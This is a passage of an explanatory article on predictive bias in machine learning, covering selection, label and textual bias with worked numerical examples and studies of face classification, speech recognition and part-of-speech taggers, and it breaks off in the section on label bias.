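# Four sources of predictive bias in machine learning: selection, label, textual and over-amplification bias

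## What predictive bias is and where the four sources come from

A model has predictive bias when its outputs or errors differ systematically between groups of people in a way that its intended use does not justify. The groups may differ in age, gender, dialect or any other characteristic. A model that screens job applications, flags abusive posts or marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence can be biased even if nobody intended it. The term comes from research on admissions tests. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2020), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, carried it over to natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They traced the bias to four sources: training data from the wrong mix of people, wrong or prejudiced labels, stereotyped associations between words, and a fitting process that widens differences already in the data.

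### Learning to predict from examples

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning, in which a computer learns a rule from examples that already have answers. For example, a housing office might want software to flag urgent repair requests among those it receives in writing. Each past request is an example. Its words are the features (X), the information available when the prediction is made. The caseworker's decision, urgent or not urgent, is the label (Y). A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions (written Ŷ, "Y-hat") match the labels as closely as possible. The office then runs the fitted model on new requests that no caseworker has read.

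Such a model has to generalise, because memorising old requests would not help with new ones. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, this requires examples that are numerous enough to reveal subtle patterns, varied enough to cover the cases that will come up, and annotated well enough that their labels can be treated as the truth.

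"As closely as possible" usually means on average. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, picks the parameters that minimise the average error on the training data. A low average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If the model errs on 8% of requests from older tenants and 20% of requests from younger ones, and older tenants wrote 90% of the requests, the overall error rate is 9.2%, less than half the rate for younger tenants.

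The source population is the people behind the training examples, and the target population is the people to whom the office applies the model. Developers often check a model by cross-validation, which means splitting the data at random, fitting the model on one part and testing it on the rest. Both parts come from the source population, but Shah and colleagues point out that people often apply models to data from a different population. A disparity can therefore appear in use even if the developer's test did not show it.

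### The definition from standardised testing

An admissions test is effectively a predictive model. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that the questions correspond to features and that the score, typically a weighted sum of the answers, is used to predict an outcome such as college grades. Testing researchers call this outcome the criterion.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought such tests under public scrutiny, and soon afterwards T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses a single line, fitted to everyone's data, to predict grades from test scores. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts lower grades than its members go on to get, and biased in their favour if it consistently predicts higher ones. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT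 at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias between Black and white students. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get, though Hutchinson and Mitchell remark that the grades may be more biased than the test scores.

Swinton (1981), in *Predictive Bias in Graduate Admissions Tests*, used a slightly different definition, in which a test has predictive bias if it gives systematically different predictions for subgroups who do equally well on the criterion. Cleary instead compared people with equal test scores and looked at how they did later.

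These two definitions are different. Richard Darlington had expressed both as conditions on correlations in 1971. Suppose the outcome correlates at 0.2 with group membership and at 0.5 with the test score. Cleary's condition then holds if group membership and test score correlate at 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, while the condition that matches Swinton's wording holds if they correlate at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The formulas assume normally distributed quantities. The two conditions agree only when the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. A test can therefore meet one definition and fail the other, so whether it is biased depends on which comparison is meant.

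Swinton also held that calling a test biased requires naming a specific prediction situation: "the same instrument may be biased in one application, but unbiased in another." Earlier researchers had disagreed on this point. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Cleary and Darlington treated bias as a property of the test itself, while Robert Thorndike and others in the 1970s held that fairness lies in how people use a test.

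Shah and colleagues quote both of Swinton's statements, replacing "test" with "predictive model" and keeping the second otherwise intact. They too treat bias as a property of a model in a given application. They say they generalise the definition in two ways. They put it into the notation of supervised learning, with a true outcome Y and a prediction Ŷ. They also let the attribute (A), the characteristic across which one compares the model's behaviour, be continuous, like age or a personality score, as well as categorical, because psychologists have found that continuous scores describe people better than categories do.

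### Ideal distribution, outcome disparity and error disparity

The framework measures bias against an ideal distribution, P(Y|A), which is the distribution of outcomes that a given application should produce for each value of the attribute. This can differ from the real distribution. For example, if a system that writes sentences about computer scientists reproduced the present share of men in the profession, most people would not call its output ideal. Shah and colleagues leave the choice of ideal distribution to whoever applies the framework. They concede that the choice can be hard because the real distribution may be unavailable and people may disagree about the right one (a later section covers this disagreement). When people cannot agree on an exact target, Shah and colleagues suggest choosing a direction, such as moving pronouns for computer scientists towards an even split.

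The choice of ideal can determine whether a system has a disparity, as a case discussed by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan shows. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that, in many US cities, the share of white residents whose neighbourhood had the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods for efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. On the same numbers, the system has a large disparity if the ideal is equal access, but it may have none if the ideal is to serve whichever neighbourhoods are cheapest to reach.

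With the ideal fixed, an outcome disparity exists when the distribution of predictions for an attribute departs from it:

Q(Ŷ|A) ≁ P(Y|A)

Here Q is the distribution the model produces and ≁ means "is not distributed like". An error disparity exists when the size of the errors, ε = |Y − Ŷ|, has a different distribution for one value of the attribute than for another:

Q(ε|A = i) ≁ Q(ε|A = j)

For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0, ε is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average of ε is the error rate. If either disparity exists in the target application, the model has a predictive bias there.

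In the housing office example, suppose 100 older and 100 younger tenants write in, 30 requests in each group are truly urgent, and the office takes 30% as the ideal for both groups. Two imaginary models might perform as follows.

| Model | Tenants | Flagged as urgent | Urgent but missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | older | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A | younger | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
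| B | older | 30 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | younger | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Model A has an outcome disparity but no error disparity. It is wrong equally often about both groups, but its mistakes always speed up repairs for older tenants and delay them for younger tenants. Error rates alone would not reveal this disparity, because the absolute value in |Y − Ŷ| removes the direction of an error. Model B has an error disparity but no outcome disparity. It flags the right number of younger tenants but picks the wrong ones a third of the time.

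Shah and colleagues propose measuring an outcome disparity with the log-likelihood ratio, 2(log p(Y|A) − log p(Ŷ|A)), which is zero when prediction and ideal match. For Model A and younger tenants, it is 2(ln 0.30 − ln 0.20), or about 0.81. For older tenants, it is about −0.58, negative because the model flags too many of them. For an error disparity, the ideal is always the same error at every value of the attribute.

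Together, the two formulas cover most of what Swinton had in mind, but they drop the comparison between people who are identical on the criterion. Suppose instead that 50 of the older tenants' requests and 20 of the younger tenants' are truly urgent, and that the office accepts those rates as ideal. A third model misses 10 urgent requests and raises 10 false alarms in each group. It flags the ideal 50 and 20 requests and makes 20 errors in each group, so it is unbiased by both formulas. Yet it catches 80% of the urgent requests from older tenants and only half of those from younger ones, so two people with equally urgent problems have different chances of being flagged because of their age. Comparing errors separately among urgent and non-urgent requests would reveal this. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* gives a parallel definition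 from psychological measurement that keeps the comparison between identical people. Under that definition, a model is biased if subgroups at the same true level get different predicted levels, or if its accuracy differs between them.

### Other things called bias

In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average value differs from the true value it is meant to estimate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of estimated delivery times that are consistently a few hours too early. This kind of bias can occur without any difference between social groups, and errors can differ between groups without any statistical bias overall. If estimates are three hours early everywhere, they are statistically biased, but the error is the same in every neighbourhood. If they are two hours early in one neighbourhood and two hours late in another of the same size, the errors average to zero, so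 there is no statistical bias overall even though the estimates mislead both neighbourhoods. Because the word "bias" causes this confusion, the three authors mostly avoid it and write of "demographic disparities".

*Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes further senses of "bias" in machine learning. An inductive bias, which every learning method needs in order to learn, is whatever leads the method to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the examples. A "bias" in a neural network can also be a parameter that does not depend on the input features. Neither sense concerns groups of people as such.

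A useful prior is the sense of bias most easily mistaken for a fault. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what one expects before seeing any evidence. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, treat it as a bias that is neither good nor bad. The housing office, for example, may reasonably expect more burst pipes in January. Such an expectation does harm when people keep it despite contrary evidence or apply it where it was never meant to be used. Shah and colleagues likewise see nothing wrong with a dialogue system for elderly users that works differently from one for teenagers. Whether such a difference counts as predictive bias depends on the ideal distribution for the intended use.

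### Where the four sources enter

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan divide the work of building and using a model into measurement, which reduces the world to rows and columns of data; learning, which turns the data into a model; and action based on the model's predictions. A disparity shows up in the predictions, but its cause lies earlier in the process.

Shah and colleagues built their taxonomy around that gap. Earlier papers in the field, they argue, each corrected one symptom under the name of "bias", often without making clear where it came from, and a correction to the symptom can leave the origin untouched. The same symptom can also have different causes. A program that tags parts of speech may do worse for young writers because it learned from old newspapers, and a hate-speech detector may do worse for Black writers because annotators misread their posts. Both are error disparities, but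 more varied training text, which would help the tagger, would not correct the annotators. The taxonomy therefore assigns each source to a step in the pipeline:

- Selection bias enters with the choice of examples, when the people in the training data differ in make-up from the target population, as they would if the housing office trained its model on a web form that few older tenants use.
- Label bias enters with the recorded answers, when these are systematically wrong for some groups, perhaps because caseworkers tended to underrate one group's complaints.
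- Textual bias enters through the language itself and its conversion into numbers, either because groups use words differently or because the numbers store stereotypes about them.
- Over-amplification enters during fitting, when a model turns a difference between groups in its training labels into a larger difference in its predictions.

### The names of the sources

Authors use different names for the four sources, mostly without harm. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) calls them label, sampling, semantic and amplifying bias. Hovy and Prabhumoye use data, annotation, input representations and models, and add research design as a fifth source. *An LLM-based methodology for the automatic detection of bias*, a study of a corpus of biased Wikipedia text, still uses these five sources.

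Shah and colleagues call the third entry above "semantic bias" and use the term narrowly, for unwanted associations stored in a representation, or embedding, the list of numbers by which a model encodes a word or text. If the texts behind an embedding mention male doctors and female nurses more often than the reverse, the numbers for "doctor" end up closer to those for "he". *On the Origins of Bias in NLP through the Lens of the Jim Code* (2023) gives "representation bias" and "intrinsic bias" as other names for the same thing.

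Language can also mislead a model when no stereotype is involved. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which is praise from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious case: words that help reveal depression in one group do not indicate it in the same way in another. Shah and colleagues start from the fact that groups write differently, but they classify the consequences mainly as selection bias, a shortage of the right people in the training data. A representative sample does not always fix the problem. If half the writers in the data are teenagers and half are octogenarians, a model that sees only the sentence about the performance must still give it one reading, which will be wrong for one of the two groups.

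From here on, "textual bias" covers both usage difference and semantic bias. Usage difference means that groups use different words for the same thing, or the same words to mean or signal different things. Semantic bias, as Shah and colleagues define it, is a stereotyped association between words and groups in a model's representation of language.

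## Selection bias from unrepresentative training data

Shah and colleagues write the condition for selection bias, a mismatch in make-up between the source and target populations, as

Q(A_source) ≁ P(A_target)

where Q(A_source) is the distribution of an attribute, such as age, in the training data and P(A_target) is its distribution in the target population. Labels do not appear in the condition, so a sample can be biased even if every label in it is correct. (Annotators can be unrepresentative too, but that distorts the labels and belongs to the next section.)

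Selection bias depends on the target population, so the same data can be biased for one use and not for another. Suppose a housing office collects its training examples from a web form, where tenants over 65 send 10% of the requests. The model has no selection bias by age if the office applies it only to requests from that form, but it does if the office later applies it to transcribed phone calls and tenants over 65 make half of those calls. Selection bias also depends on which attribute is compared. A sample can match the target population on age but differ greatly from it in dialect, so a claim that a dataset is "representative" is incomplete unless it specifies both the population and the attribute.

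Features and labels sometimes come from different people. Shah and colleagues give the example of pairing tweets, whose writers have a skewed age distribution, with labels from census surveys that have no such skew. Only the features then need correcting, which a researcher can do when combining users into communities.

### How a small share becomes a large error

With two groups, the average error that empirical risk minimisation makes as small as possible is

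share₁ × error₁ + share₂ × error₂

so each group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the data. Imagine a change to the model that would cut errors in group 2 by five percentage points and raise them in group 1 by one point. If group 1 supplies 90% of the data, the change raises the average by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, and the fitting procedure rejects it.

Suppose each person has a score x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People in group 1 are actually positive if they score above 0.5, while those in group 2 are positive only if they score above 0.7. The model must use a single threshold t for both groups. For any t between 0.5 and 0.7, it wrongly rejects the members of group 1 who score between 0.5 and t, an error rate of t − 0.5. It also wrongly accepts the members of group 2 who score between t and 0.7, an error rate of 0.7 − t.

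| Share of data from group 1 | Threshold | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

With 90% of the data from group 1, the best threshold is 0.5, and all the errors are in group 2. The result would be the same at 51%, because any move away from 0.5 would still add more errors in the larger group than it removed in the smaller one. With equal shares, all thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 give the same overall error rate of 10%. Rebalancing the data therefore moves errors between the groups without removing any. It also doesn't guarantee an equal split, since nothing in the fitting procedure favors 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.7.

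The example also shows that representative data can produce unequal errors. If the target population is also 90% group 1, there is no selection bias, but the model still misclassifies a fifth of group 2. A mismatch between the training data and the target population raises the average error. If the target population is 90% group 2, the threshold of 0.5 gives an average error of 18%, whereas a threshold of 0.7 would give 2%.

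If the model can use a separate threshold for each group, it can choose 0.5 and 0.7 and make no errors on either group, whatever the mix. It can do this without a field labelled "group" if other features, such as vocabulary or accent, reveal the same information.

Even this model has to estimate both thresholds from examples, and its estimate will be less precise for the smaller group. If it puts each threshold halfway between the nearest negative and positive examples, its average error for a group with n examples is roughly 1/(2n). With 100 examples in a 90:10 mix, that is about 0.6% for group 1 and 5% for group 2. With 10,000 examples in the same mix, it is about 0.006% and 0.05%. Real labels are noisy, which makes estimates improve more slowly, typically with the square root of the number of examples. The single-threshold model would still misclassify about 20% of group 2 after ten million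 examples.

Under-representation therefore does lasting harm only when groups differ in how features relate to outcomes and the model cannot express that difference. Otherwise, the harm comes from having too little data about a group, and collecting more data will reduce it even if each group's share stays the same. In practice, the harm may continue for some groups because nobody collects enough data about them.

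### Part-of-speech taggers and old newspapers

The best-known early case in language technology involves part-of-speech taggers, many of which were trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by middle-aged white men. The taggers make more errors the more a writer differs demographically from the typical *Journal* author of that time. Shah and colleagues call this the "Wall Street Journal effect" and credit Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard with first documenting it in 2015.

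In *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) tested three taggers on tweets. They collected tweets containing spellings associated with African American Vernacular English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, such as "brotha" for "brother" and "skreet" for "street". A professional annotator then tagged 100 sentences with such features and 100 without.

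| Tagger | Training or adaptation | Correct tags, with dialect features | Correct tags, without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | newswire | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE | adapted to Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK | adapted to Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

The gap was much smaller for the two taggers whose developers had adapted them to Twitter, as one would expect if selection bias caused it. But the taggers also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, and 100 sentences per group is a small sample. Spelling is also an imperfect guide to who is writing. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated that about one in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter came from people quoting or discussing the dialect. A smaller gap also does not guarantee better results for dialect writers. ARK had the smallest gap, but GATE tagged dialect writers' sentences more accurately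 than ARK did, and its gap was larger because it was even more accurate on other writers' sentences.

*Stylistic Variation in Social Media Part-of-Speech Tagging* (Balusu, Merghani and Eisenstein, 2018) looked at social connections instead of demographic labels. It found that taggers were more accurate in some parts of a social network than in others, and that accuracy depended on training with a balanced sample of the network instead of texts from one narrow community. The paper also tested a model with several "experts", each tied to a region of the network, which is similar to giving each group its own threshold. This model did not improve tagging, though similar designs had helped in other language tasks. Being able to treat groups differently is evidently not enough in practice, possibly because dividing a limited dataset among experts leaves each with less to learn from.

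Suvanto, in *Part-of-speech taggers' performance reduces on novel data sets*, shows that standard taggers do worse on a newer test set, and notes that many people consider tagging a solved problem because reported accuracies reach about 97%. The study tested a change of text rather than of people, so it does not show whether the demographic gap persists.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs (IJB-A) and 86.2% of another (Adience). Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could fail on most of them and still score well overall.

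They therefore assembled a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final skin type classifications on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and they grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017.

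| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, and reporting only that would have hidden all of these differences between groups. Splitting the results by gender alone or skin type alone would have hidden some of them. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

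Poor photographs could also have explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types. The pattern held in this group, where Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

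The check makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the errors, but it does not show that unrepresentative training data caused them. None of the companies disclosed what data it used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. A general shortage of darker faces does not fit the Face++ results well, because that program did equally well on darker and lighter men. A shortage of darker-skinned women in particular would fit, and so might a tendency to classify ambiguous faces as male.

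These figures describe gender classification products from 2017. Face recognition is a different task, which matches a photograph to a particular person, and its errors can lead to wrongful accusations when police use it. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which systems used by US law enforcement were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. They left for later work the question of whether the intersectional pattern they found also appears when systems identify or verify people.

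### Speech recognition

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. They measured each system's word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript.

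The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Every system had a large gap, from Microsoft's (0.27 against 0.15) to Apple's (0.45 against 0.23). The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong is useless, 23% of Black speakers' snippets got useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues also investigated the cause of the disparity. The speech recognisers combine an acoustic model, which turns sound into candidate words, with a language model, which estimates which word is likely to come next. The study found little evidence that vocabulary or grammar was responsible. The systems' vocabularies included between 98% and 99% of the words spoken by each group, and Black speakers' word sequences were, on average, easier for three public language models to predict. The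 researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Since the wording was the same, the remaining explanation was pronunciation, rhythm and other features of the sound.

This locates the problem in the acoustic models but does not show what caused it. Koenecke and colleagues call too little training audio from Black speakers "the likely cause", but they inferred this from the systems' output and did not test it by varying the training data. They acknowledge that region could account for some of the gap, since the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. They also note that one set of interviews dated from 2004 and had been on cassette. They argue against the regional explanation by pointing out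 that errors rose with the density of dialect features in a snippet. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 at the two Californian sites.

Speech recognition systems have since grown much larger. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this growth had closed accent gaps. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, and in each dataset compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. Most of these highest-error accents were those of people who speak English as a second language, and none was African American English.

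The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. On one, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech had a gap of 10 points. On the other, the Irish one, the gap widened with each of the last few releases until it returned to its historical average. Progress for minority accents was also erratic. Meta's MMS, built to cover more than a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than the version of Whisper released before it on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

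These results are good evidence that scale alone has not reliably closed the gap, but weaker evidence that there has been no progress. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 to count as significant, so a slow narrowing of the gap could go undetected. The systems also come from different organisations with different aims. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers neglect minority accents because their tests rarely include them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accent diversity, which is a form of selection bias in the test data. The argument is plausible, but they did not separate the effect of unrepresentative tests from that of the training data.

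A second audit, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), does include Black speakers. It reports word error rates by ethnicity for nine models, including newer ones that use a large language model to produce the transcript. Results from six of the nine show how much the gap in error rates between ethnic groups varies.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
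| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Within both the Whisper and the Qwen families, the larger model has a smaller gap between its error rates for Black and white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, yet it transcribes Black speakers more accurately than Whisper-large-v3, whose error rates for the two groups are nearly equal. Larger models can also be less accurate for some groups. On a separate set of recordings sorted by accent, Whisper's error rate for Indian English was 13.2% in the medium model and 19.0% in the large one.

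Such a table does not show the composition of the training data. Whisper-large-v3 had a 9.4% error rate for white speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, and a shortage of white voices in its training data is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps the groups said different things or recorded themselves under different conditions. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (November 2026) leaves the central question open. The remaining disparity might shrink with more data and larger models, or it might be tied to particular features of the dialect and how they combine. A later section explains how an experiment can separate these possibilities.

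### Filters that change who is in the data

A sample can become unrepresentative without anyone intending it. Large collections usually pass through automatic filters, and a filter that rejects some people's material more often changes the make-up of what remains. Buolamwini and Gebru describe this for photographs. The makers of MegaFace, a collection of a million images, used a face-detection program to find faces in Flickr photographs, so any kind of face the program tended to miss would be under-represented. The makers of IJB-A avoided a detector for this reason, but four-fifths of the people in their collection were still lighter-skinned.

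Large language models raise the same problem on a far larger scale. Before the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers collect text from the web and discard much of it. Common filters drop pages that contain words on a blocklist or that a classifier scores as low in quality. A group's share of the text shrinks if a filter keeps a smaller fraction of its pages than of everyone else's. Suppose writers of one dialect produce 10% of the pages, and the filter keeps 30% of theirs and 60% of the rest. Their share falls from 10% to 3 / (3 + 54), or 5.3%, even though the filter uses no information about the writers.

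Detecting this requires knowing who wrote the pages, which web text seldom records. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues used the self-descriptions that people post on their websites. How filtering affects the finished model is a separate question. A large model can often tell which dialect a passage is in, so by the reasoning of the two-threshold example, such a filter should do harm mainly by making some people's text scarce. The harm would be greatest for groups that wrote little to begin with.

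Classifiers can also help reduce selection bias. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to select recordings for further training of an existing American English recogniser. The recogniser's error rate on African American English fell by 7.7% in relative terms, and its disparity with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Because the researchers changed the training data and then measured the result, this is more direct evidence that training data contributes to the disparity than an audit of finished products can provide.

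### Stratified sampling and reweighting

If the make-up of the data is wrong, the direct remedy is to correct it. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws a set number of examples from each, so that the sample has the target's proportions by design. Reweighting keeps the existing examples but counts some more than others. The weight for each group is

weight = target share / source share

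Suppose the housing office has 1,000 requests from its web form, 900 from younger tenants and 100 from older ones, but the two groups are the same size in the target population. Each younger tenant's request gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each older tenant's request gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, so each group's weighted total is 500. If 20% of the younger tenants' requests and 40% of the older tenants' are urgent, the estimated share of urgent requests is 22% without weighting and 30% with it, and 30% is correct for the target population.

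Weighting increases variance, meaning that the result depends more on which individuals happened to be in the sample. Half of the total weight now falls on 100 people. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or 360 using the unrounded weights. If requests vary about as much in both groups, the weighted average is only as reliable as an unweighted average of 360 requests, and its variance is about 2.8 times that of an unweighted average of 1,000.

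Stratifying the existing data can cause an even greater loss. To get equal numbers, the office would have to discard 800 of the younger tenants' requests and work with 200 in total. Drawing 500 new requests from each group would avoid both losses, but the office would have to collect 400 more from the people who were hard to reach in the first place.

Neither method adds information about the smaller group. Counting each of the 100 requests five times adds no new requests, so a model flexible enough to treat the groups separately will learn nothing new about older tenants. Weighting is impossible for a group with no examples, because its source share is zero. It also assumes that the older tenants who used the web form resemble those who did not. If those who did not use it write about different problems, giving the form users a larger weight will not add those problems to the data.

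Survey researchers have long used these methods, and Shah and colleagues list many applications to language data. In 2014, for example, Aron Culotta reweighted Twitter users by race and gender to estimate the health of US counties. Correcting for several attributes at once is difficult because the data become sparse. Fifty states, two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 10,000 combinations, many of which will be empty in any ordinary sample. One solution is multilevel regression, which estimates sparse combinations partly from similar ones. Correcting each attribute separately is easier but can fail completely. For example, a photograph collection that is half lighter-skinned women and half darker-skinned men is balanced by gender and by skin type but contains no darker-skinned women.

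Another family of remedies changes the model instead of the sample. One design that Shah and colleagues describe penalises a model during training for encoding information about a demographic attribute. Li and colleagues used this design in 2018 and improved performance across demographic groups, although other researchers found that the model usually retains traces of the attribute. Removing the attribute helps if the model has been relying on it as a misleading shortcut. But if the groups need different thresholds, as in the two-threshold example, a model without the attribute has to use a single threshold for all of them.

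All of these corrections require knowing which attribute matters. Shah and colleagues imagine that a trait nobody now records, such as left-handedness, could turn out to affect a model's errors. No one could then reweight old data by that trait. They recommend documenting in detail how each dataset was collected, so that later researchers can at least trace problems its makers did not foresee.

The recorded attribute may also be only a proxy for the one that matters. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, the median error rate for Black speakers was 0.20 in Rochester, where they used few dialect features, and 0.38 in Princeville, a rural North Carolina town where they used the most. If a developer filled a quota of Black speakers entirely in Rochester, the data would match the target population by race but contain very little of the speech that the systems get wrong.

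## Label bias from human annotation and proxy targets

Selection bias concerns who is in the training data, while label bias concerns the answers recorded for them. Shah and colleagues write its condition as

Q(Y_source|A_source) ≁ P(Y_source|A_source)

where Q is the distribution of recorded labels for each value of the attribute and P is the distribution that the same people ought to have. Both sides describe the source population, so a dataset can match the target population perfectly and still have label bias. If caseworkers marked 15% of younger tenants' repair requests as urgent when 30% really were, the housing office's data is biased even if it covers every tenant.

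Labels can be wrong because annotators, the people who label the examples, misread a group's language or hold stereotypes about it. Annotators may also come from a different community than the people who wrote the texts, and judge those texts by their own community's standards. Or the label may be a proxy target, a measurable quantity that developers predict in place of the one that matters. For example, a model meant to predict crime may be trained on arrests, which differ from crimes even when police record every arrest accurately.

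Recruiting a more representative pool of annotators does not necessarily stop them from misreading posts. Suppose a fifth of the population knows a certain dialect, and everyone else mistakes one of its harmless phrases for an insult. Five annotators from a perfectly representative pool label each post by majority vote. A post containing the phrase gets the right label only if at least three of the five know the dialect, which happens about 6% of the time.

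The formula compares totals, so it does not detect labeling errors that cancel out. If annotators label 50 of a group's hateful posts as harmless and 50 of its harmless posts as hateful, the recorded share of hateful posts is correct even though 100 labels are wrong.

### Why the usual test misses biased labels

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B write 1,000 posts each, and 100 of each group's posts are hateful. Annotators correctly label all 200 as hateful. They also label 90 of group B's 900 harmless posts as hateful, because those posts contain a word that group B uses as a friendly greeting but the annotators read as an insult. A developer trains a model on some of these labels, tests it on the rest, and finds that its predictions match the annotators' labels perfectly.

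| Group | Truly hateful | Flagged by the model | Accuracy on the recorded labels | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 190 | 100% | 10% |

Nearly half of the posts that the model flags from group B are harmless, yet it scores perfectly on the test for both groups. More data with the same kind of labels would not help. A better model that recognised the greeting would score only 95.5%, because it would disagree with 90 of the 2,000 labels. A developer who compared the two models on this test would pick the biased one. Methods that equalise error rates between groups would not correct the bias either, because the measured rates are already equal.

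Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same point about diagnosis. If doctors systematically miss a disease in one group, and the test set contains the same missed diagnoses, nobody can detect the resulting errors from that test set. Detecting them requires better labels for at least a few cases. In the example above, a speaker of group B's dialect who reread 20 of the group's flagged posts would typically find nine or ten mistakes.

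### Random errors and real disagreement

Now suppose that annotators wrongly flagged the 90 harmless posts from group B at random, through inattention. No feature separates those 90 posts from the other 810, so a model with enough data learns that such posts are usually harmless and classifies all of them correctly. It scores 91% for group B on the recorded labels, although its true accuracy is 100%. When labeling errors are systematic, the measured score can instead make a model look better than it is.

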